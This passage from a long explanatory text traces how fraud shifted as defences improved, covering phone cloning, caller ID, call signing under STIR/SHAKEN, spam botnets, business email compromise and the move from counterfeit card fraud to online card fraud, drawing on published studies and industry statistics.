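But carriers could count cloning more easily than subscription fraud, because it was hard to tell a fraudster who never paid from an ordinary customer who couldn't. Kimberly Eubank, a fraud manager at BellSouth, had heard that about a third of bad debt was unrecognised subscription fraud, though she did not know whether the share was that high. More fraud therefore probably moved from cloning to subscription fraud than the recorded losses suggest. The figures measure losses, not offenders, so the number of former cloners among the new fraudsters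 is unknown.

### Caller ID in New Jersey

Callers were once anonymous even without a cloned phone, because the person who answered could not see who was calling. To identify an obscene caller, a phone company had to attach a device called a trap to the victim's line and compare the numbers it recorded with the victim's log of the calls. In the late 1980s New Jersey Bell introduced two simpler services. Caller ID displayed the caller's number and cost $6.50 a month, plus about $70 for the display unit. Call Trace recorded the last caller's number for the authorities and cost $1 per use.

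Clarke (1990), in *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers*, compared 57 exchange areas that had both services with 155 that had neither, using company records for June to September of 1988 and 1989. In the areas with the services, traps fell by about 70%. Some victims there were using Call Trace instead, so Clarke added the police cases that began that way, which rose from about 10 a month to about 300. The combined count fell 25%, compared with a 4% fall in the other areas. Complaints did not rise in the areas without the services, so there was no sign that callers had turned to victims there.

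An earlier trial in Hudson County suggested that a few display units could protect many people. Traps fell by a third there, although fewer than 1% of customers had bought Caller ID. Callers could not tell which phones had a display. Clarke warned that this effect might fade as callers realised how small the risk was, as had happened with drink-driving after Britain introduced the breathalyser.

Clarke also doubted that the records measured the number of calls. Company staff may have advised victims to buy Caller ID instead of setting a trap, and some customers may have dealt with the caller themselves. Police usually wanted three to five successful traces before opening a case, so many complaints may never have been counted. In October 1989 alone, customers used Call Trace 23,728 times. Only about 15% of trap requests concerned obscene calls. The study also could not separate the effects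 of Caller ID from those of Call Trace. Clarke concluded that only a survey of customers in both kinds of area could show whether nuisance calls had become rarer.

Caller ID spread slowly. By 2001, twelve years after households could first get it, 43% of American homes had it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Telephone Caller Identification (Caller ID)*.

### False numbers and cheap calls

Caller ID could deter people because the phone company normally supplied the number, based on the line the call came from. But businesses with their own switchboards could supply a number themselves, so that calls from any desk showed the main office line.

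Internet calling gave almost anyone the same ability. The caller's software fills in the number to display, and for years the phone companies carrying the call passed it on without checking it. Displaying a number other than the caller's own is called caller ID spoofing. It has honest uses, such as letting a doctor who phones from home display the clinic's number. But by 2006 Alaska was considering a bill to make false caller identification a crime (Steiner, 2006).

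Scammers fake local numbers because people are more likely to answer them, and banks' numbers to make a story about a frozen account more believable. In a kidnapping hoax, the victim's phone may show a relative's name. Scammers can also change the number for each call, so blocking one number doesn't stop the next call.

Internet calling made mass calling cheap as well. Software can dial thousands of numbers at once, play a recording and transfer only the people who respond to it to a human caller. If a call costs one cent and a victim pays $2,000, one victim in 200,000 calls covers the cost of calling, excluding staff and moving the money. The hypothetical phone gang described earlier paid 50 cents a call, so it needed one such victim in 4,000 calls.

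### How phone companies sign calls

In December 2019 Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, to require a system for verifying displayed numbers. The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it. Large carriers had to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021, and most smaller ones followed over the next two years. It works as follows:

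1. The caller's phone company decides how far it can vouch for the number the caller wants to display. Its answer is called an attestation.
2. The company creates a short record of the displayed number, the number called, the time and the attestation. It signs the record with a private cryptographic key.
3. The signed record travels with the call through any other companies on the route.
4. The recipient's phone company uses the signer's public certificate to check the signature, and checks that the record matches the call.
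5. The recipient's company considers the result along with other information, such as the number's recent calling pattern, and delivers, labels or blocks the call.

Attestation has three levels. At level A, the company knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number. At level B, it knows the customer but has not confirmed that the customer may use the number. At level C, it knows only where the call entered its network, which is usual for calls from abroad.

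A valid signature shows which company vouched for the call and that nobody has altered the record since, but not that the company checked properly or that the caller is honest. A scammer who rents a number in the ordinary way can make fraudulent calls with level A attestation. In January 2024 the carrier Lingo Telecom gave level A to political robocalls that displayed someone else's number, and it later agreed to pay the FCC $1 million.

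The signature is therefore more useful for tracing a call than for judging it. Investigators can go straight to the company that signed the call, instead of having to ask each company on the route who passed it the call.

### Older networks and foreign gateways

The signature travels in the message that sets up an internet-based call, and older telephone switches can't pass it on. One old switch along the route is enough to remove it, even if the companies at both ends have modern equipment. The recipient's company then can't tell a legitimate call that lost its signature from a scam call that never had one, and blocking every unsigned call would stop many legitimate ones. In 2025 the FCC proposed requiring companies to authenticate calls on their older networks too.

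Calls from abroad enter the United States through a gateway company, which often knows only which foreign carrier handed it the call. Since June 2023 the FCC has required gateway companies to sign unsigned calls that display American numbers, but they can usually give only level C truthfully. They must also respond within 24 hours when investigators trace a call, and block calls from numbers that should never be used for outgoing calls, such as a government agency's inbound helpline.

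Displaying an American number on a call from abroad can be legal. American travellers do it when they phone home, and so do foreign call centres working for American companies. The law forbids spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm, and in 2018 Congress extended that ban to callers in other countries. American regulators have limited power to punish callers abroad, so in practice the rules depend mainly on the companies that carry the calls.

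Foreign callers can also obtain genuine American numbers, so they don't need to spoof them. On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The FCC aimed to prevent Chinese espionage as well as scam calls. The ban's effect will depend partly on whether those firms can still get numbers through other companies.

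### Do-not-call lists and call blocking

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has run a national do-not-call list since 2003. By September 2025 people had registered 258.5 million numbers, according to *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (FTC, 2025). Telemarketers must remove those numbers from their own lists at least every 31 days. Automated sales calls are illegal without the recipient's written permission, even if the number is not on the list.

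The list stops calls only from companies that intend to obey the law. Between about 9,400 and 12,100 organisations consulted it in each of the five years to 2025. Scammers have no reason to consult it, so growth in the list doesn't show that people are better protected against fraud.

Call blocking works without the caller's cooperation. Phone companies and apps look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of very short calls from one number, and label or stop the calls. Scammers can respond by using each number only briefly. Some tools protect only people who switch them on, and in September 2026 the FCC was still publishing guides to activating them on iPhones, Android phones and the three largest mobile networks, according to WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026).

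Carriers also offer services that let a business prove its identity and display its name on the recipient's phone. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, promotes these services in *What can the U.S. teach the world about disrupting scams at scale?* and notes that carriers may flag or block calls they cannot authenticate. That would make it harder to spoof a participating bank's number, but calls from honest callers who have not joined may also be labeled with a warning.

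### Calls and complaints since 2021

Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half after 2021, then rose again. The table gives the FTC's figures for fiscal years ending in September. The total includes complaints about live callers and calls of unknown type.

| Fiscal year | All complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million |
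| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million |

Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls remained about 48% lower than in 2021, according to its latest figures. The agency does not verify complaints, and its announcement said that the calls themselves had fallen by that much. The number of calls has changed much less. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives annual totals of between 50 and 55 billion for the five years to 2025, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025.

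Those totals come from YouMail, a company that sells call protection and estimates national volumes from the calls its users receive. The totals include robocalls that people want, such as appointment reminders. In July 2026, telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of robocalls (2.13 billion of 4.35 billion), according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

There are some signs that robocalls have declined modestly. Americans received 48.7 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, the lowest twelve-month total since November 2022, according to *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (YouMail, 2026). *Robocalls spike to pre-pandemic levels* (Morris, 2021) puts the average at about 159 million a day in February 2021, shortly before large carriers had to start signing calls. The average in July 2026 was about 139 million a day, or 12% lower, although July's total was the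 highest for any month in a year.

It is unclear why complaints fell so much more than calls. Labels and blocking may have reduced the number of calls that people notice, which would be a benefit even if scammers dialled just as often. People may also have stopped complaining because it seemed pointless. YouMail's totals also can't show how many calls there would have been without signing and blocking.

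Losses remain large, at $2 billion in 2025 according to *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026). The 29.6 billion in that title includes text messages, so it is not comparable with YouMail's totals.

### Who lost the money and who ran the network

Phone companies had the technical skill to fight both cloning and robocalls, but much stronger reasons to fight cloning. A carrier lost money on every cloned phone and controlled the network the clone had to use, so it could install a defence and keep the savings. When a scam robocall succeeds, the person who answers loses the money. The company that lets the call into the phone network may earn a fee for carrying it. The recipient's company has to deal with annoyed customers, but it handles the call only at the end of its route.

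The small carriers that resisted buying anti-cloning equipment are evidence that this difference matters. They had access to the same technology as the large carriers, but their own losses were too small to justify buying it, even though going without it hurt other carriers. Robocalls create the same problem on a larger scale, because a scammer needs only one careless company to get calls into the network.

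Incentives explain only part of the difference. Stopping cloning required only a technical check of whether a phone belonged to the account it was using, whereas stopping scam calls requires judging the caller's intent, which no signature can establish. Even if every phone company lost money on every scam call, some scammers would still get through with numbers they had rented legally.

The FCC has tried to penalize phone companies that do too little to stop illegal robocalls. Phone companies must register in a public database and describe how they prevent these calls. If the FCC removes a company from the database, other phone companies must refuse calls that come directly from it. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies at once. State attorneys general want it to tighten the database rules, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.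 Removal can put a phone company out of business, but it comes only after the FCC has found a violation, and the owners may be able to register again under another name.

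## Spam, phishing and business email fraud

Internet calling made robocalls cheap and let callers choose the number they displayed. Email had similar features from the start. Sending a message cost almost nothing, and the sender's software filled in a "From" address that the receiving server did not check.

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, grew quickly once the public came online. In the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which set rules for commercial email, the US Congress cited an estimate that spam had risen from 7% of all email in 2001 to more than half. Email providers began to refuse messages from internet addresses known for sending spam. Spammers responded by sending through botnets, networks of other people's computers that they had infected with malicious software, so the messages came from thousands of addresses with no record of spam.

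### What a million emails earned

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm to find out what spam earned. Storm's operators relayed instructions through some infected computers to others, which sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines so that they would serve as relays, then altered the instructions passing through them. Links in emails that Storm would have sent anyway now led to harmless copies of the sellers' websites, where the researchers could count visitors.

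The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days in the spring of 2008.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |
| Value of those purchases | $2,731.88 |

The campaign produced one purchase for every 12.4 million emails, or about $7.90 in sales per million sent. Spammers who hired a botnet paid a little under $80 per million and typically had to share the sales revenue with the pharmacy. At those prices, the campaign would have lost a lot of money. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves, since using their own botnet required little beyond maintaining it.

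Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity. Scaled up to the whole of Storm, their figures implied pharmacy sales of about $9,500 on each day the campaign ran, or $3.5 million a year if it ran every day. A security expert at IBM had put Storm's earnings at "millions and millions of dollars every day". The researchers' sales estimate was based on only 28 purchases, so chance alone could have moved it by a third or more, and they warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

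People were much more willing to run a program than to buy pills. In another Storm campaign, a fake greeting card invited recipients to run a program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one. One in every 265,000 emails led someone to run it, about 47 times the pharmacy campaign's success rate. The criminals' original program would have added each of these computers to the botnet.

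### Spam's share of email

Figures from two security companies show that spam peaked around 2009 and 2010. MessageLabs, a filtering business owned by Symantec, reported that spam reached a monthly high of 92.2% of email in August 2010.

| Year | MessageLabs | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 84.6% | – |
| 2008 | 81.2% | – |
| 2009 | 87.7% | 85.2% |
| 2010 | 89.1% | – |
| 2011 | – | 80.3% |
| 2012 | – | 72.1% |
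| 2025 | – | 45.0% |

The MessageLabs figures come from Global Security Mag's *Symantec announces MessageLabs Intelligence 2008 Annual Security Report*, Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report* and the SANS Internet Storm Center. Kaspersky published its own figure for 2009. The next two figures come from SC Cyberworld's *Spam in 2011* (2012) and Professional Security, and the latest comes from Kaspersky (2026).

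When spam's share of email is this high, it understates changes in the amount of spam. If spam makes up 90% of email and half of it disappears, the share falls only to 82%. Kaspersky's percentages imply 5.8 spam messages for every non-spam message in 2009 and 0.8 in 2025, a drop of 86%. Spam itself may have fallen by less, because receipts, newsletters and automatic notices have increased the amount of non-spam email. The percentages also come from the email of Kaspersky's clients and partners, who have changed over those sixteen years.

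Estimates of spam volume have problems too. Dark Reading's *Spam now accounts for 78.6 percent of all email traffic* (2011) reported that spam volume in January 2011 was 65.9% lower than a year earlier, but that spam's share of email fell only from 83.9% to 78.6%. If both figures covered the same email, the number of legitimate messages would have roughly halved in a year, which is hard to believe.

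### The McColo shutdown

On 11 November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. Criminals had been using McColo's servers to control six major botnets, and the disconnection stopped instructions from reaching the infected computers. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other organisations reported falls of between 5% and 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from organisations that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it.

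*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) found the same effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some customers, the provider rejected email sent to nonexistent addresses. This check stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, and about 50,000 a day after it. Blocklist rejections also fell by more than spam as a whole. Simple checks had therefore already been catching much of the spam that disappeared, so customers protected by those checks noticed less of an improvement.

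Spam began to rise again within two weeks of the shutdown and was back at its old level after four months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Later shutdowns of hosting companies reduced spam for even less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported that spam recovered less than a month after 3FN's closure and two days after Real Host's. Botnet operators had probably learned to keep spare control servers elsewhere.

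### Filters

Filters mainly reduce how much spam people see, whereas the McColo shutdown reduced how much spammers sent. A learned filter is software that uses examples to work out which features distinguish spam from wanted email. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 messages of each kind, and a certain phrase appears in 50 of the spam messages and one of the wanted ones. A new message with that phrase has a 50 in 51 chance of being spam, or 98%. Real filters combine many such clues, including the sender's address and the links, and users add examples whenever they mark a message as spam. A filter on the provider's equipment protects every customer at once, as the phone carriers' software against cloning did.

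Filters were already effective while spam was near its peak. Kanich and colleagues had the Storm botnet also send its pharmacy emails to test accounts. About 7 in every 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, about 2 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through 131 per 100,000. The test covered one campaign over a short period, so its results can't be used to rank the providers, but they show that most email could be spam while many users saw little of it.

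Filtering may at first have increased the amount of spam sent. When messages are nearly free, a spammer can make up for blocked ones by sending more, and Kanich and colleagues believed that spammers had done so. But the cost eventually becomes significant. If a filter stops 99% of messages, a spammer who pays $80 per million sent must spend $8,000 to reach a million inboxes.

Kaspersky attributed the fall in spam in 2012 mainly to filters, which by then ran on almost every email system. It also credited digital signatures on email, as well as cheap legal advertising online, which gave sellers an alternative to spam. Kaspersky sells filters, so it has an interest in crediting them, but it gains nothing from crediting legal advertising.

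### Checking the sender

Three standards now let a receiving server check whether an email comes from the domain it names, such as a bank's web address. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its email. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a public key that the domain's owner published. Neither standard requires the domain it checks to match the one in the "From" address that the recipient sees. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) adds that requirement and lets the owner ask other providers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

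Domain owners adopted these standards slowly, partly because a mistake in setting them up can block their own email. Since February 2024, however, Google has required anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to use all three, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing emails and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. A company that ignores these rules risks being unable to email many of its customers, so a few large providers can change how senders everywhere behave.

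Email authentication confirms the domain but, like the signing of phone calls, does not show that the sender is honest. A criminal can register a domain that differs from a supplier's by one letter and pass every check. The checks also do not detect a criminal who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox.

### The sellers' banks

By 2010, most spammers who advertised goods worked on commission for affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops, took the card payments and arranged delivery. The spammer typically received 30% to 50% of each sale. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace.

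Researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the websites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. Usable card records for 76 of the orders showed that the payments went to only 13 banks. Three of those banks served the sites behind more than 95% of the spam. That percentage measures advertising, so the three banks' share of sales may have been different.

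Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One registrar accounted for almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a new domain could cost less than $1 and a new server was available on demand, whereas opening a merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks. In the four months after the study, several programmes changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen.

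Brand owners soon began to target this chokepoint. An investigator would buy a counterfeit product online and complain to Visa or MasterCard, which identified the seller's bank. The bank could dispute the complaint, but it faced rising fines if it accepted the complaint and did nothing (Krebs on Security, 2012).

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 affiliate programmes over two years by repeatedly buying from them. Merchant accounts usually went out of use within a month of a complaint. The table shows what the researchers found when they next ordered after an account went out of use, with or without a complaint.

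| Outcome | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Programme used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Programme used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced a programme to change banks but seldom put it out of business. Among pharmacies, orders stopped succeeding after complaints about 4 of 32 accounts, a slightly smaller share than for accounts without complaints. Among software sellers, orders stopped succeeding after complaints about 6 of 16 accounts, compared with 8 of the 44 accounts without complaints. Being forced to change banks could still be expensive, since banks often held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

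Software sellers suffered most. Microsoft began its complaints in November 2011, according to Savage (2013), and within days sellers announced that their banks had frozen their accounts. McCoy and colleagues quote a forum user who reported soon afterwards that all the pirated-software programmes had closed. They attribute this to Microsoft's persistence in complaining about every software programme and following each one to its new accounts. A Latvian bank that several programmes used was also caught in a banking crisis that month, so the complaints may not explain all of the disruption.

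Surviving sellers tried to spot the investigators among their customers. Some pharmacies phoned buyers or demanded photo ID, which drove away real customers too. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. By 2016, payment processors that served counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to McCoy (2016).

Cutting off spammers' income can reduce the amount of spam they send. At the end of 2010, spam fell from 80.2 billion messages a day to 33.5 billion in about two weeks. MessageLabs partly attributed the drop to the closure of SpamIt, a large pharmacy programme, although three botnets had also gone quiet for reasons it could not fully explain.

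### Why some scam emails are implausible

A pharmacy's website can serve any number of customers automatically, but an advance-fee scam, in which the offender promises a fortune and then asks for payments to release it, can take weeks of correspondence with each victim. Although the emails cost little to send, replies from people who will never pay waste the offender's time.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that this explains why so many of these emails tell an absurd and familiar story. Sceptical people ignore it, and those who answer are more likely to pay. In Herley's model, pursuing everyone in a group is profitable only if

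share who would pay > cost of a failure ÷ (net gain from a success + cost of a failure)

Suppose a gang spends $20 corresponding with each person who replies, and a victim pays $2,000, for a net gain of $1,980. The gang makes a profit only if more than 1% of the people who reply send money. The table compares two hypothetical letters sent to the same addresses.

| Letter | Replies | Victims | Share who pay | Takings | Cost of replies | Profit |
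|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 2,000 | 15 | 0.75% | $30,000 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| Implausible | 200 | 10 | 5% | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |

With the implausible letter, the gang gets five fewer victims but saves $36,000 of work. The same reasoning suggests that people could defend against the scam by wasting the gang's time. If 2,000 other people answered the implausible letter for that purpose, they would raise its costs to $44,000 and the gang would lose money.

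Herley's argument rests on a model, not on data about which emails succeed, and scammers may simply be copying old scripts. The result also depends on expensive labour. If an AI model cut the cost of each correspondence to $2, a scammer would earn $26,000 from the plausible letter and $19,600 from the implausible one.

### From selling pills to stealing payments

As spam declined, a larger share of it was fraudulent. Phishing emails imitate a bank, employer or other trusted organisation to obtain passwords or card numbers. Kaspersky's *Spam levels subside in 2010* reported that the share of email that was fraudulent had doubled in a year, and that malicious files were about 2.6 times as common. By 2011 criminals were also sending more phishing emails tailored to chosen recipients, known as spear phishing. Phishing remains common. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reports that the company's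 software blocked 554 million attempts to follow phishing links that year.

Complaints about merchant accounts may have encouraged this shift, because a criminal who steals passwords doesn't need a merchant account. But they cannot have started it, since fraud was already growing in 2010, a year before Microsoft's campaign. How many pill sellers became phishers is unknown.

Business email compromise (BEC) is the most expensive form of email fraud. The offender impersonates an executive, supplier or lawyer to get a payment sent to an account the offender controls. In a typical case, the offender breaks into a supplier's mailbox, reads the messages, waits for a large invoice and then emails the customer new bank details. The email may come from the supplier's real address and contain no link or attachment, so a filter has little to detect. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file would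 expose most such frauds.

The table gives the IC3 figures for BEC, with the average calculated from them.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

At the 2025 average, 29 successful frauds would bring in more than Storm's pharmacy campaign might have sold in a year. A few hundred well-targeted emails can therefore do more financial harm than billions of advertisements, so spam's falling share of email is a poor measure of losses.

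Losses from business email compromise (BEC) rose only 3% between 2023 and 2025, while losses from all crimes reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose 67%, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. BEC's share of the total fell from 24% to 15%. BEC losses did not surge as AI made convincing emails easier to write, but these figures cannot show what losses would have been without better defences.

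### Freezing the payment

Most BEC victims pay by bank transfer, and the money often stays in the receiving account for a time before the offender moves it. The FBI set up a Recovery Asset Team at IC3 in 2018 to help recover money during that delay. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the transaction details. The team then asks the receiving bank to freeze the money and, if some has already moved, contacts the next bank. For transfers abroad, it works through the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and FBI offices overseas.

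In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases, in which offenders had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of it. The cases also included technical support scams and account takeovers, so 58% is not a recovery rate for BEC alone. It also doesn't apply to fraud in general, because victims who notice too late have less chance of a freeze and may never enter the process. Frozen money still has to be returned to its owner.

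A freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a criminal's account after receiving an email from someone posing as a title company. The team had the account frozen. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

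Account takeovers are harder to stop this way. An offender who controls a victim's account can send 50 or more payments to different banks at once, and the team then has to contact all of those banks before the money moves again.

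## Counterfeit cards and the move to online card fraud

A payment card's magnetic stripe has the same weakness as an early mobile phone, because it gives every device that reads it the same card number, expiry date and short security value. A thief can record these by hiding a small reader in the slot of a cash machine, a method called skimming, and then write them onto a blank card that a shop's terminal cannot tell from the original.

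A chip card contains a tiny computer that proves the card is genuine much as later mobile phones did, with a secret key that never leaves the chip. For each purchase in a shop, the chip uses the key to calculate a code from the amount, the date, a random number from the terminal and its own count of past transactions. The bank that issued the card approves the payment only if its own calculation gives the same code, so a thief who records the code cannot use it for another purchase. The chip stops thieves from copying the card, and the PIN stops most of them from using a stolen one. Neither protects the number printed on the card, which may be all a thief needs to buy something online, by phone or by post. The industry calls this card-not-present fraud.

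### Who paid for counterfeits

Britain's conversion to chip and PIN cost more than £1 billion, according to American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud*. Banks had to issue new cards and shops had to buy new terminals, and neither was much use without the other.

The card networks dealt with this through a liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of fraud to a party able to prevent it. Previously, when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that issued the genuine card usually bore the loss. Under the new rule, if the genuine card had a chip but the shop's terminal could read only the stripe, the loss fell on the shop's bank, which normally passed it on to the shop. If the shop had a chip terminal but the card had no chip, the issuing bank still paid.

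Suppose a shop took £2,000 a year in counterfeit card payments and a chip terminal cost £300. The terminal would have saved the shop nothing before the rule changed, but would have paid for itself in under two months afterwards.

British banks began rolling out chip and PIN in October 2003. The scheme started operating on 1 January 2005, when liability also shifted, and PINs became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*. APACS was then the payments industry's trade body.

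### The counterfeit peak of 2008

Counterfeit fraud at British tills fell by more than two-thirds, from £105.9 million in 2004 to £31.1 million a few years later. But total losses from counterfeit British cards peaked in 2008, three years after the liability shift. Banks had kept the magnetic stripe so cards would work in countries without chip terminals, and criminals copied stripes in Britain to make counterfeits for use in those countries.

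UK counterfeit card losses rose from £110.6 million in 2003 to £129.7 million in 2004, according to Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK*. Growth rates in ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* imply that losses had dropped to about £99 million in 2006. They then climbed to a peak of £169.8 million in 2008, according to Statista's *Value of annual counterfeit losses on UK-issued debit and credit cards*. Fraud abroad nearly doubled in the two years to 2008, according to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*.

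This way of getting around the chip stopped working as other countries installed chip terminals. Counterfeit losses fell to £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025, 97% below the peak. UK Finance attributes the fall to the chip's introduction in Britain and its later spread around the world. As with car immobilisers, the timing of the fall depended on how widely the technology was installed, but British cardholders had to rely on shops in other countries to install it.

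### The United States in 2015

The card networks introduced a similar liability shift in American shops in October 2015, more than ten years after Britain's. Before then, issuing banks usually paid for counterfeit fraud, so shops had little reason to buy chip terminals, and banks had little reason to replace hundreds of millions of cards with chip cards that few shops could read. Most American terminals also contacted the bank about every purchase, so banks could block a suspicious card quickly even if it had no chip.

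Britain's experience also gave American banks little reason to expect a fast return. The fall in counterfeit fraud at British tills saved about £75 million a year, and at that rate it would take more than 13 years to recover £1 billion. Chip and PIN also reduced fraud with lost and stolen cards, so Britain's actual return was higher, but most American banks could not expect the same benefit because they did not ask credit card customers for a PIN.

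Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American shops that had switched to chip readers was 76% lower in December 2018 than in September 2015. That figure leaves out any fraud that moved to shops that had not switched. Petrol stations, for example, faced high costs to replace their pumps, and the card networks postponed the chip liability rule for them until April 2021.

The Federal Reserve's payments study estimated that fraud on in-person card payments nationwide fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote card payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Remote fraud grew by more than in-person fraud fell, although online shopping was growing too.

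The American switch to chip terminals probably helped British cardholders. Counterfeit losses on British cards fell by more than half between 2016 and 2018, though other countries were also installing chip terminals in those years.

### How much British fraud moved online

In the first half of 2005, card-not-present losses rose 29% from a year earlier, from £70.2 million to £90.6 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK*. Losses from all other card fraud fell by £53.6 million over the same period. These figures, the earliest, partly support the observers who blamed chip and PIN for driving criminals online. But even if displacement caused the whole £20.4 million rise, it offset less than two-fifths of the fall in other card fraud.

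Between 2004 and 2008, card-not-present losses rose by £178 million, while other card losses fell by only £72 million. Displacement may explain part of that rise, but online shopping also gave criminals many more places to use a stolen card number.

Card-not-present fraud was already growing fast before the liability shift. It rose 24% in 2004, according to The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005), and APACS linked the rise to the growing number of businesses that took orders remotely. Online card payments had increased fivefold since 1999. Card-not-present fraud then grew by 16% in 2006, 37% in 2007 and 13% in 2008, with no single jump when shops converted.

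The table shows the British series over two decades. The 2004 figures come from The Register and Professional Security, the 2008 figures from Statista, MPA and Electronic Payments International, and the rest from UK Finance.

| Year | Counterfeit | Card-not-present | All card fraud | Fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m | £504m | 14.1p |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m | £609.9m | 12p |
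| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | £618.1m | 8.4p |
| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m | £671.4m | 7.0p |
| 2023 | £4.7m | £360.5m | £551.3m | 5.8p |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £594.9m | 5.7p |

Total losses did not rise steadily between these years. Electronic Payments International reports that they fell 28% in 2009 alone, to £440.3 million.

### Displaced or contained?

Since 2016 the main change in card-not-present fraud has been from fewer large losses to many small ones.

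| Year | Card-not-present cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.44 million | £432.3m | £300 |
| 2018 | 2.05 million | £506.4m | £247 |
| 2021 | 2.43 million | £412.5m | £170 |
| 2023 | 2.13 million | £360.5m | £169 |
| 2025 | 3.20 million | £423.5m | £132 |

Criminals succeeded in using a card in more than twice as many cases by the end of the period, but total losses fell 2%. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so the fall in real terms was much larger. The average loss per case fell by more than half, which suggests that banks now stop a criminal sooner, or that criminals keep purchases small to avoid notice.

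Fraud losses per £100 spent show the risk to each pound. If this ratio had stayed at its 2016 level, card fraud would have cost about £877 million in 2025, £282 million more than it did. The ratio is less reliable for tracking change over a single year. UK Finance's figure fell from 6.0p to 5.7p in 2025, but FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* reports a rise from 4.5p to 4.6p. Both use the same fraud losses, so they must measure spending differently.

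Banks also stopped a larger share of attempted card fraud, preventing about 61p of every £1 in 2016 and about 69p in 2025. These are the banks' own estimates of what criminals would otherwise have taken.

Some of the fraud between 2004 and 2008 can fairly be described as displaced, because criminals took copied magnetic stripes abroad and card numbers online. Losses since 2016 are better described as contained. By then, counterfeit fraud had shrunk so much that little of the later online fraud could have come from it. But only the financial losses were contained, since millions of people still had to cancel a card and dispute a payment, even if their bank refunded them.

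### Checking the online shopper

Shops and banks were slower to protect online payments than payments at the till. Visa and MasterCard offered early checks (Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode) that asked online shoppers to prove their identity to the bank, but many shops did not use them. A shop normally bore the loss from a fraudulent remote purchase, so the issuing bank had less reason to press for change.

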